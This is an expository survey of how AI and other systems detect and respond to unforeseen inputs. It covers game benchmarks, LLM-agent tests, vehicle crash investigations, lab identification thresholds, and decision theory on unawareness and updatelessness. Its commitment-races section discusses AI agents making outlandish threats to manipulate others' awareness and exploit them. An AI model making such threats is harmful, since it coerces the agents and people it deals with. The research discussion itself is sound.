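In the board game Monopoly, players buy properties and charge each other rent until all but one are bankrupt. SAIL-ON's testers had a library of about 45 to 50 changes to the game, according to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025). Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report their agent's results from one of the programme's independent evaluations in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three baseline agents, with one lasting change introduced partway.

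The testers used three categories of change. A class novelty adds a new kind of object or action, such as a new type of property. An attribute novelty changes a value, such as a rent or a mortgage rate. A representation novelty rearranges existing elements, such as by moving properties around the board or into different colour sets. Before any change, the agent won 76% of its games and the next best team's agent won 64%.

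| Change | Trials correctly detected | Games won | Best detection by a rival | Best win rate by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 20% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 20% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 24% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 80% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 90% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 20% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 3% | 58% |
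| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 13% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 20% | 68% |

The agent detected hard representation changes in only 32% of trials but won 82% of the games. It detected hard class changes more often, in 48% of trials, yet won only 29% of the games, barely more than the 25% that would be an equal share among four players. A rival won 43% of games with the same class changes, although no rival detected them in more than 24% of trials. Doctor and colleagues explain that "easy", "medium" and "hard" refer to how difficult a change is to accommodate, so detection need not fall as the difficulty rises.

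The agent's design may explain why how well it noticed changes did not match how well it coped with them. It rates each move by the value of its property, the rents it expects to collect and pay, and the benefit of completing a colour set. It reads many of these quantities from the current state of the game, so if the properties move, it can use their new positions whether or not it reports a change. The formula probably has no term for a new type of action, so detecting one would not help the agent use it or defend against it.

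The comparison is between different changes, though, and some may have made the game easier for this agent. It won 94% of games after medium attribute changes, far more than before any change. A direct test would give the agent the same change with its detector on and off.

### People and agents in Angry Birds

Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) come closer to such a test in *NovPhy*, because they told some agents when the change happened. They used Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They applied one change from each SAIL-ON level to each of five kinds of physical task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a target. In all 40 combinations the old solution stops working, so an agent could detect the change just by noticing that it had started to fail.

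The 47 human players correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, taking 1.07 tasks on average. Datalab, the best of the agents that had to detect changes for themselves, did so in about 45% and took around eight tasks. An agent that raised alarms at random scored 28%, because its alarms sometimes happened to come after the change. Part of the gap between people and agents may exist because people played at most four normal tasks before the change and agents played up to 40, which gave the agents many more chances to spoil a trial with a false alarm.

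Agents often failed to adapt even when they knew about the change. Two learning agents with an added method for adapting to novelty did well when some objects became magnetic. They solved 72% and 75% of the later tasks, compared with 69% for people, although the agents had 40 tasks in which to adapt and people had four. But when the slingshot moved to the other side of the screen, neither agent solved any of the later tasks, while people solved 97%. Under inverted gravity, the agents solved at most 1% and people solved 92%. Both agents relied on a supplied program that calculated shots for the original conditions, which they could not revise.

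People could also adapt to a change without noticing it. When an upward air current grew stronger in tasks that needed one direct hit, their success did not depend on whether they had detected the change.

Holder and colleagues, who include a DARPA official, draw the same lesson from SAIL-ON's three main evaluations, though they don't publish the full results. An agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents coped because their methods never relied on the detail that had changed. Characterising a change did not help agents much either, contrary to what the hotel example suggests. One possible reason is that agents had to describe changes in terms of the eight levels, and an agent can't work out where to aim just from knowing that a change concerns "relations".

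### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models use software and tools that can change without notice. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) introduces a grid puzzle whose dynamics can change partway through. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) tests agents with a large collection of changing tools, and the best system completed 42.3% of its tasks. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the changes rather than the ordinary difficulty of the tasks.

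*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a changed rule. A model has to choose one of four actions for each of a series of cases, in settings such as finance or healthcare. A hidden rule determines the best action, and the model can investigate it by trying out cases of its own, called probes. Partway through, without the model being told, a different measurement replaces one of those the rule depends on, and the effect of another reverses.

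Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. On a separate 100-point measure of how well they identified what had changed, they scored 64 and 48. Six of the eight models had learned enough of the original rule that the change could lower their scores. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change, and by the end were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

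In 36.3% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could assess, the model described the rule the same way before and after the change. Models also had more trouble recognising that a familiar measurement now had the opposite effect than recognising that a different measurement mattered.

A model can check for a change by repeating an old probe and comparing the results. Models tended to identify the change better in episodes where they repeated more probes. But when they were forced to use more probes, their scores fell by 2 points on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models choose uninformative probes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more probes than Gemini and still recognised less of the change, so interpreting the results seems difficult too.

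The prompt describes four families of rules, and the new rule always belongs to the same family as the old one. The models therefore had to reconsider possibilities they already knew about, which is easier than thinking of a new kind of rule.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) altered computer tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They found a successful solution and identified an assumption it relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. Then they made that assumption false, for example by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions, and checked that the task was still solvable. On the largest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

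Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6's fell only from 92.7% to 74.7%. GPT-5.5's fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, but the test may favour GPT-5.5 because Singh and colleagues kept only altered tasks that it had solved at least once.

When the instructions stated exactly what had changed, models regained an average of 71.7% of their lost performance. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts without being told, so failure to notice the change does not fully explain the loss. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. The weaker models more often retried what had already failed. These figures depend on the judgement of another language model, which labelled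 each step. For these agents, unlike those in SAIL-ON, working out what had changed seems to have mattered a great deal, perhaps because a specific diagnosis such as "this folder is read-only" points to a remedy.

Training on altered tasks helped a small model, Qwen3-8B. After ordinary training, it solved 11.1% of altered tasks. When half of its training tasks were altered versions of the other half, it solved 29.5%, and its success on unaltered tasks rose slightly. Also training it to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised its success on altered tasks to 37.9%. The same method generated the changes for training and testing. On another set of tasks, training on altered versions raised success after a change only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

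## Evidence from systems in use

In the tests described so far, testers chose the novel inputs, so they could count how often a system missed them. Nobody has a list of the novel inputs a system encounters on a public road or in a hospital laboratory. Investigators usually learn of a miss because it caused a crash, a camera happened to film it, or a second test contradicted the first.

### The Tempe crash

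On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

The car's software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label, such as following the lane.

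| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
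| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object with no history of movement even though she was walking steadily across the road. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from crossings. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured speed, and only while it continuously labelled them as pedestrians.

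The software had a "none of the above" label, "other", which it first applied to the object when the car was about 100 metres away. But it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Labelling the object as unknown therefore did not make the car more cautious, and a more accurate novelty detector would not have changed that.

The car still had room to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 50 metres away. The software limited braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², built up gradually, which would stop the car from 44.6 mph in about 42 metres. By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding it would have required harder braking than those limits allowed.

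The software then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

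The hypothesis space of Uber's software did not include people crossing mid-road, although its designers knew that this happened. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered them. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated, and also criticised the company's oversight of its operators.

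Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after relabelling it. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Because the change repaired a known failure, it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unforeseen one.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, most of them minor. Readers cannot tell from this count how often the software mislabelled someone who then crossed the road safely.

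### Warnings and requests for help

A more recent investigation concerns a detector that is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for a car's cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs a driver's supervision. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. This is covariate shift, because glare and dust change how objects look to the cameras but not which classes the objects belong to.

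Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. Nine crashes among the roughly 2.4 million vehicles with the system are a poor guide to how often the detector fails. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported. The detector may also fail without causing a crash, for example if glare blinds the cameras on an empty road.

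In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to recognise the others and alert the driver. Tesla can list only the failures its engineers have found or can foresee.

A system can also ask a person for help and receive a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, that stopped on 12 January for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The taxi sent a human remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. School buses are a familiar class, so the case tells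 us more about handing a decision to a person than about detecting novelty. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The bus carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, an unusually good way to catch misses. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars before the company issued a recall in December 2025. Waymo's safety chief, quoted in Education Week (2026), said its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the United States. These figures can't be combined into a failure rate, because the 19 passes are from Texas alone and the encounters are nationwide. The Texas count also includes only passes that somebody noticed and reported.

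### Mass spectrometry and missing microbes

Hospital laboratories routinely use a reject option when they identify microbes by mass spectrometry. A laser turns some of a sample's molecules into charged particles, and the instrument calculates their masses from how long they take to reach a detector. Software then compares the resulting pattern, or spectrum, with a library of known species and scores the best match.

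*Current Status of Matrix-Assisted Laser Desorption/Ionization–Time-of-Flight Mass Spectrometry* gives the thresholds for the two most widely used systems. Bruker's Biotyper scores matches from 0 to 3. A score below 1.7 is unreliable, one between 1.7 and 2.0 identifies only the genus, and one above 2.0 can identify the species. The Biotyper can therefore give a partial answer when it can't identify the species. The VITEK MS reports a percentage, and laboratories should treat anything below 60% as unidentified.

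The right threshold depends on the microbe. For mycobacteria, which include the cause of tuberculosis, *Protein Extraction From Mycobacterium spp. for Identification by MALDI‐TOF Mass Spectrometry* treats scores below 1.6 as no identification and scores of 1.8 or higher as highly confident identifications. The mycobacterial library covers 182 of the 201 recognised species, so a laboratory knows at least 19 are missing. According to *Comparison of the BluePoint MoldID oligonucleotide array and Bruker Biotyper MALDI-TOF MS*, Bruker's usual thresholds were meant for bacteria and may not suit fungi.

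*Mould Routine Identification in the Clinical Laboratory* is a rare study in which the rate of novelty came from routine work and was not chosen by a tester. A hospital laboratory correctly identified 154 of 177 moulds. Of the 23 failures, 21 (12% of all the moulds) were species absent from the library. When the library contained the species, the method was right almost 99% of the time.

A low score can also come from a poor measurement. In the same study, four readings of the common mould *Aspergillus fumigatus* were matched to four different species, with scores between 1.30 and 1.46. A second round gave the right species all four times, with scores between 1.87 and 2.11. Repeating the test doesn't always help, though. In the second round for another mould, a wrong match scored higher (1.856) than the correct one (1.805).

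A higher threshold rejects many correct answers. *Decision criteria for MALDI-TOF MS-based identification of filamentous fungi* found that raising it from 1.7 to 2.0 reduced accepted identifications by 23.75%, while the share of accepted answers that were correct rose by only 2%. At 1.7, the laboratory's own library gave 32 strains the wrong species name, in each case because close relatives have similar spectra. Such similarity also makes near novelty hard to detect, but here it causes errors even for species in the library.

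Two studies of insects used the same technique but got opposite results for species missing from the library. In *Identification of French Guiana sand flies using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry*, all 37 specimens of missing species scored below 1.7, while 157 of the 162 specimens of listed species scored above it and were correctly named. This clear gap in scores made the missing species easy to reject. In *Identification of Southeast Asian Anopheles mosquito species using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry*, which used a different scoring system, 12 spectra from missing species had a median score of 42.6, well above the 28.9 for other wrong answers. All 12 scored above 31. *Optimizing filamentous fungi identification by MALDI-TOF MS* accepts fungal identifications on that system from a score of 20, a threshold at which all 12 would have received the name of another species. Twelve spectra are too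 few for a reliable miss rate, but they show that a threshold that works for one group of organisms may fail for another.

A laboratory can easily count its "no identification" results, but a confident wrong match looks like any other accepted result until someone checks it with another method, such as DNA sequencing. The fungal study with the threshold of 20 counts both "no identification" and a wrong name as incorrect, even though "no identification" prompts further tests and a wrong name may lead a doctor to choose the wrong drug.

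### Clinical images

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that diagnostic software often receives images unrelated to its task and still produces probabilities for them. It also notes that hospitals take images under standardised conditions, which limits the variation among known inputs and may allow simpler detectors to work. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets of tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans, and concluded that choosing medical detectors by their performance on ordinary photographs would probably give suboptimal results.

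*Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) uses scans from routine care to test whether an image-generating model's uncertainty reveals vascular stents, the small tubes that hold blood vessels open, when its training scans contained none. The paper measures detection by AUROC. A warning would be clinically valuable because a model that has never seen a stent might draw an ordinary vessel in its place.

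The training and external test scans come from different sites and scanners, which makes the test more realistic but harder to interpret, because a new scanner alone could raise the model's uncertainty. Comparing scans with and without stents from the same scanner would separate the effect of the stent from that of the scanner. The researchers also chose stents in advance and know which patients have them. A hospital using the model would have no such labels for implants and diseases that nobody thought to test.

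### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses unfamiliar inputs in its guidance on machine learning. A developer has to specify the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within that domain "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Checking the distribution matters because an image could have normal brightness, contrast and sharpness but combine them in a way that hardly ever occurred in training.

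Under other objectives, the system should monitor its outputs and its confidence, and record all monitoring results. Users should have procedures for responding to the monitors, and should learn of unsafe conditions in time to act. The recorded data should be enough to detect departures from expected behaviour and reconstruct what led to them. None of these objectives limits the share of unfamiliar inputs that a monitor may miss.

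The guidance is not binding law. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, but a paper EASA (2026) presented in September still lists them as a proposed amendment. American rules for test cars were looser at the time of the Tempe crash. The NTSB noted that federal guidance included the operational design domain among its safety elements, but that developers did not have to follow it or submit a safety assessment.

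### Counting misses nobody noticed

Benchmarks usually contain many novel inputs and count every false alarm equally. In use, unfamiliar inputs may be rare enough that most alarms are false, and the consequences of a false alarm vary enormously. A laboratory can check an alarm by repeating a test or sequencing a sample, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash. Uber therefore delayed its car's emergency response, which also delayed its response to real emergencies.

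Benchmark scores such as AUROC also measure only how well a detector flags novel inputs, but in use somebody often has to act on the flag. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, to an operator who had been watching her phone. The Tesla drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities. The Waymo taxi's remote assistant had time to answer but gave the wrong answer.

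An operator can estimate how many misses went unnoticed by checking a random sample of the inputs that the system accepted. If 300 checks find no misses, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate among accepted inputs is below about 1%. This might be practical for a laboratory. To show with the same confidence that a car misses fewer than one hazard in 100,000 encounters, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 encounters and find no misses. They would also have to be able to recognise a miss. DNA sequencing can identify a mould, but a person reviewing a street scene may overlook the same hazard that the car missed.

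## How an unreliable novelty flag should change a policy

A novelty flag raises the probability of the catch-all, the hypothesis that something is missing from the agent's list of possibilities, but it doesn't indicate what is missing. The size of the increase depends on the detector's error rates and on how common novel inputs are.

### The value of a flag

The following calculation uses invented figures and comes from no published study. Suppose a detector flags 40% of novel inputs and 5% of known ones, and 1% of all inputs are novel. Then

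$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.01}{0.4 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.075$$

A flag thus raises the probability that an input is novel from 1% to 7.5%. If 2% of inputs are novel, a flag raises the probability from 2% to 14%. Without a flag, the probability falls only from 1% to about 0.6%, which offers little reassurance.

Suppose also that the loss is 10 for treating a novel input as known, 1 for deferring to a person, and 0 for acting on a known input. The table gives the losses over 10,000 inputs.

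| Share of novel inputs | Novel inputs missed | Inputs flagged | Cost of deferring when flagged | Cost of never deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 535 | 1,135 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 120 | 570 | 1,770 | 2,000 |

Acting on this detector's flags is worthwhile in the second case but not in the first. Deferring is better when the probability of novelty exceeds 1/10, the ratio of the two losses, and a flag from this detector raises the probability to that level only if at least 1.4% of inputs are novel. A response with a smaller loss lowers the threshold. If deferring carried a loss of 0.5, acting on flags in the first case would produce a total loss of about 868, less than ignoring them would.

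The operator may not know the share of novel inputs. If 1% and 2% seem equally plausible, the decision depends on their average, 1.5%, which makes deferring slightly better. Counting flags does little to show which share is correct. The detector should produce 535 flags if the share is 1% and 570 if it is 2%, but chance alone typically shifts the count by about 23. A longer record would reduce the effect of chance, but a false alarm rate of 5.35% instead of 5% would also produce 570 flags with only 1% of inputs novel.

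The 40% is even harder to justify. It is the probability of a flag if the catch-all is true, and Wenmackers and Romeijn left such probabilities as symbols because "something else" makes no predictions. A benchmark can measure it only for the novelties the benchmark contains. If the detector catches just 10% of the novelties that turn up in use, a flag raises the catch-all's probability from 1% to 2%, and if it catches 5%, a flag is not evidence of novelty.

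### Responding to a flag without a new idea

An agent can choose how to respond to novelty flags before any arrive, because a rule like "defer when flagged" refers only to things the agent already understands. Even an updateless agent can follow this rule, since its policy assigns an action to every observation it might make, including flags. Similarly, a patient can decide in advance to stop taking a new medicine if she develops any symptom the leaflet doesn't list.

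Awareness grows later, if at all, when somebody forms a new hypothesis such as "this medicine causes muscle pain". The patient then has a reason to reconsider the policy itself, because she chose it without considering that possibility.

*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) describes a manager who can do a job herself or delegate it to an employee. She knows of two things the employee might do, and delegating is better for her in both cases. The employee also has a third option that she has never thought of, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he takes the third option, and the next time she does the job herself. Her choice to delegate was reasonable given what she knew, and it led her to discover, without any detector, that her picture of the situation was incomplete.

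### Searching for what is missing

A flag can prompt a search for the missing possibility. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, worked out when this search can succeed. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a standard model of repeated choice. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In their version the agent knows only some of the available actions, but it can choose to explore, which may reveal another.

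The discovery probability *D(j, t)* is the chance that the *t*th exploration of a state reveals a new action, given that *j* remain to be found and the previous *t* − 1 explorations failed. It can rise with each failure, as when someone looking for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check. It can also fall, as when someone looking for a mathematical proof grows more doubtful. It stays constant for random trials in a fixed set of possibilities.

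Halpern and colleagues give an example in which an agent may search for ever without success. It knows one action and knows that exactly one better action exists. It even knows the better action's reward. The chance of discovery is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The probability that the first *t* attempts all fail is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

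The probability that the agent misses the better action is 5/8 after three attempts and stays above 1/2 however long it searches, even though the agent knows everything about that action except what it is.

A search's reliability depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities *D*(1, *t*) over all attempts. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee a reward close to the best possible. If the sum is infinite, the URMAX algorithm can learn to act almost optimally. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) states that for this learning to take a practical amount of time, the sum over the first *T* attempts must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of *T*. "Practical" here means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the required precision.

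The table shows how many attempts an agent would need to find a single missing action.

| Chance of success on attempt *t* | Attempts for a 99% chance | Attempts for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 90 | 135 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 99 | 999 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | Impossible | Impossible |

URMAX treats any action it has not yet tried often enough as leading to the highest possible reward, so it tries every action discovered so far. It also explores each state until the discovery probabilities add up to ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten states, δ at 5% and a constant 5% chance of discovery, that takes 134 explorations per state. URMAX doesn't require the number of actions as an input. It starts with low estimates of the problem's size and raises them as it runs.

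These results concern the average reward over an unlimited future, where the reward lost during any finite search has no effect on the average. A doctor with an hour to decide therefore can't use them to judge whether searching is worthwhile. The results also assume that the agent knows its discovery probabilities and that exploring never changes its state. The second assumption suits thinking or simulation better than trying out medicines.

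Rong and colleagues applied the model to a humanoid robot, which learned several ways of walking forwards and backwards. The robot could represent every sequence of joint movements from the start and was unaware only of which ones were useful. It therefore had a definite set to search, unlike a food inspector who suspects that her list of explanations is incomplete.

A short search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Suppose a flag raises the probability that something is missing from 1% to 7.5%, and each search attempt has a 5% chance of success if something is missing. Ten attempts then have only a 3% chance of finding anything. If all ten fail, that probability falls from 7.5% to about 4.6%, still well above the original 1%.

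### Commitments made before a discovery

An agent can also make a discovery after committing to a policy. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do then. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first but can perfectly predict how she will respond to each move. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves after the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare.

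If Alice decides on the spot, she will swerve once the opponent has dared, because −1 is better than −10. The opponent foresees this and dares. Being updateless is attractive because it lets her follow a policy of daring whatever happens. The opponent then foresees a crash and swerves, so she gets 0.

Now suppose that some opponents dare regardless of Alice's policy, perhaps because of unusual preferences or a commitment of their own. Let *p* be her prior probability of meeting one. If she always dares, her expected payoff is

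$$(1-p)\times 0 + p\times(-10) = -10p$$

If her policy is to swerve when the opponent dares, both kinds of opponent will dare, and she gets −1 for certain. Swerving is therefore better when *p* exceeds 1/10. The detector example had the same threshold because the choice there was also between a possible loss of 10 and a certain loss of 1.

At a prior of 5%, always daring has an expected payoff of −0.5, so an updateless Alice chooses it. If she then meets a stubborn opponent, she still dares and crashes. She accepts this because the same policy makes every ordinary opponent swerve.

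Macé and colleagues consider an Alice who has never thought of stubborn opponents. She commits to daring and expects the opponent to swerve. She realizes that the opponent might be stubborn only after it dares. A *closed-minded* agent ignores this discovery and crashes. Its policy may not even make sense after some discoveries, such as a rule that forbids the action it had planned.

An *open-minded* agent works out the prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. Alice therefore asks how common stubborn opponents are in general. She still dares if her answer is 5%, but swerves if it is 50%. If she reasoned only that the opponent has already dared and that swerving is now better, she would bring back the weakness that made her commit.

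The theory does not supply this number. Macé and colleagues mention giving both kinds of opponent equal probability, but call that unrealistic and suggest thinking about the processes that produce such opponents. Reverse Bayesianism wouldn't help, because it constrains only the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities.

### Two goals that conflict

An ordinary opponent who knows that Alice is open-minded can take advantage of her. By daring, he makes her think of stubborn opponents, and she swerves if her revised prior on them is above 1/10. The table shows her payoffs after she becomes aware of stubborn opponents.

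| Alice's response when the opponent dares | Payoff against an ordinary opponent | Payoff against a stubborn opponent | Expected payoff if half are stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues define two open-minded policies. The *ex-ante optimal* policy always follows the revised prior, so here it swerves. The *unexploitable* policy does the same unless that would let an opponent profit from having made the agent aware of something. Then it keeps the old policy, so here it dares.

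No policy can achieve both aims in this game. When Alice sees her opponent dare, she cannot tell which kind she faces, so she must respond to both in the same way. She has to be willing to crash to deter ordinary opponents, but she has to swerve to survive stubborn ones. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal policy. The case for it is strong under the revised prior, because refusing to be exploited loses Alice an average of 4 points per game.

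They also list reasons an open-minded agent might later choose to become closed-minded. Reconsidering takes computation and could lead the agent to beliefs it does not currently endorse. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

### Objections from game theory

One objection is that a revocable commitment is worth less. In ordinary Chicken, a driver who visibly cannot turn forces the other to swerve, and she loses that advantage if she can change her mind. On this view, if Alice thinks her model of opponents might be wrong, she should allow for that in her original probabilities and then commit firmly.

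Defenders of open-mindedness agree that she should include a catch-all from the start and that it might prevent some bad commitments. But including one doesn't settle what she should do when a specific possibility occurs to her. Suppose she gives the catch-all 5% and assumes that it would mean a crash. This lowers the expected payoff of daring by only 0.5, so she commits to it. If she later thinks of stubborn opponents and concludes that she should have given them 20%, the reduction becomes 2. She has to choose between the two estimates, and the second takes more into account.

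Another objection is that opponents can manipulate what an agent is aware of. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that agents will rush to commit before they have thought enough, because the first to commit can influence the rest. Macé and colleagues developed their proposal partly out of concern that early advanced AI systems might do this. Kokotajlo has objected that open-mindedness does not end the race, because an agent could make an outlandish threat just so that others would think of it, revise their priors and give in.

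Defenders reply that an agent who had been aware of such threats from the start would have made the same choice, so being manipulated into awareness leaves it no worse off than full awareness would have. Kokotajlo answers that the same defence would excuse ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to threats would also have wanted to give in had they known from the start that the threats were coming. The defenders respond that their agent considers only how likely such threats were in advance and ignores that one has arrived.

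This makes manipulation harder but does not prevent it, and much depends on how the agent sets its new prior. Suppose only 2% of opponents are really stubborn. If Alice always dared, she would lose 0.2 per game on average. If she instead assigns equal probability to stubborn and ordinary opponents, she swerves and loses 1 per game, and every ordinary opponent has a reason to provoke her. The opponent benefits from her poor estimate, so a better rule for setting priors would protect her more than refusing to reconsider.

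Formal work has not settled how far such manipulation can go. Schipper proves that repeated discovery can lead to a stable game in which rational play reveals nothing new. The proof assumes that players care only about the current round, so they have no reason to teach or mislead each other for later gain. Halpern and colleagues, in *Unintended Consequences*, leave misleading other agents to future work.

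### Demski's defence

Demski (2024) argues in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that an agent may need to revise its prior even when no new possibility has occurred to it. In one thought experiment, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss, the policy of paying after tails had an expected value of $4,950.

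Omega then returns every week with the same offer, based on the same toss. The calculation never changes, so the updateless agent pays every time. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it has known all along isn't real. Demski expects many readers to feel by then that something has gone wrong.

For a second example, suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to living on Earth and 50% to living in "Lizard World", where lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to update on evidence. The agent finds itself on Earth. An ordinary Bayesian agent would soon assign Lizard World almost no probability, but an updateless one keeps weighting it at 50% and may refuse Omega's offer in order to please the lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will contain many strange worlds like Lizard World.

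Demski describes a compromise called Eventual Learning, in which the agent acts on a prior that it updates on its observations after a delay. The agent can stay updateless about recent events, but it eventually takes every fact into account. Demski offers this to illustrate the problem and does not insist that rational agents must follow it.

He also sketches a calculation that treats the two possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will make the offer five times. One standard bargaining rule maximises the product of your final wealth in the two worlds.

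| Times you pay | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

You should therefore pay twice and then stop. Demski calls the idea hand-wavy because, in the world where you pay, you get nothing in return and would have no reason to bargain unless the deal were part of a larger one.

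Demski argues that a reason found in an agent's prior is good only if the prior is good. This is his answer to the objection that an updateless agent departs from what looks best locally only when its prior gives it a good reason. He imagines designers who have narrowed the human prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to a catastrophe if it were wrong. They would want their AI to find out which was right rather than act forever as if the two were equally likely.

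A critic of the essay pointed out that ordinary Bayesian agents can also have bad priors, such as a strong belief that a god will reward them after death for not eating apples. Demski accepts this but thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents, because only an agent that updates can use evidence to give a strange hypothesis less weight. Another critic doubted that an agent could ever know in advance which updates were safe. Demski answers that the agent can accept offers like Omega's a limited number of times, gaining some of the benefit while capping the loss.

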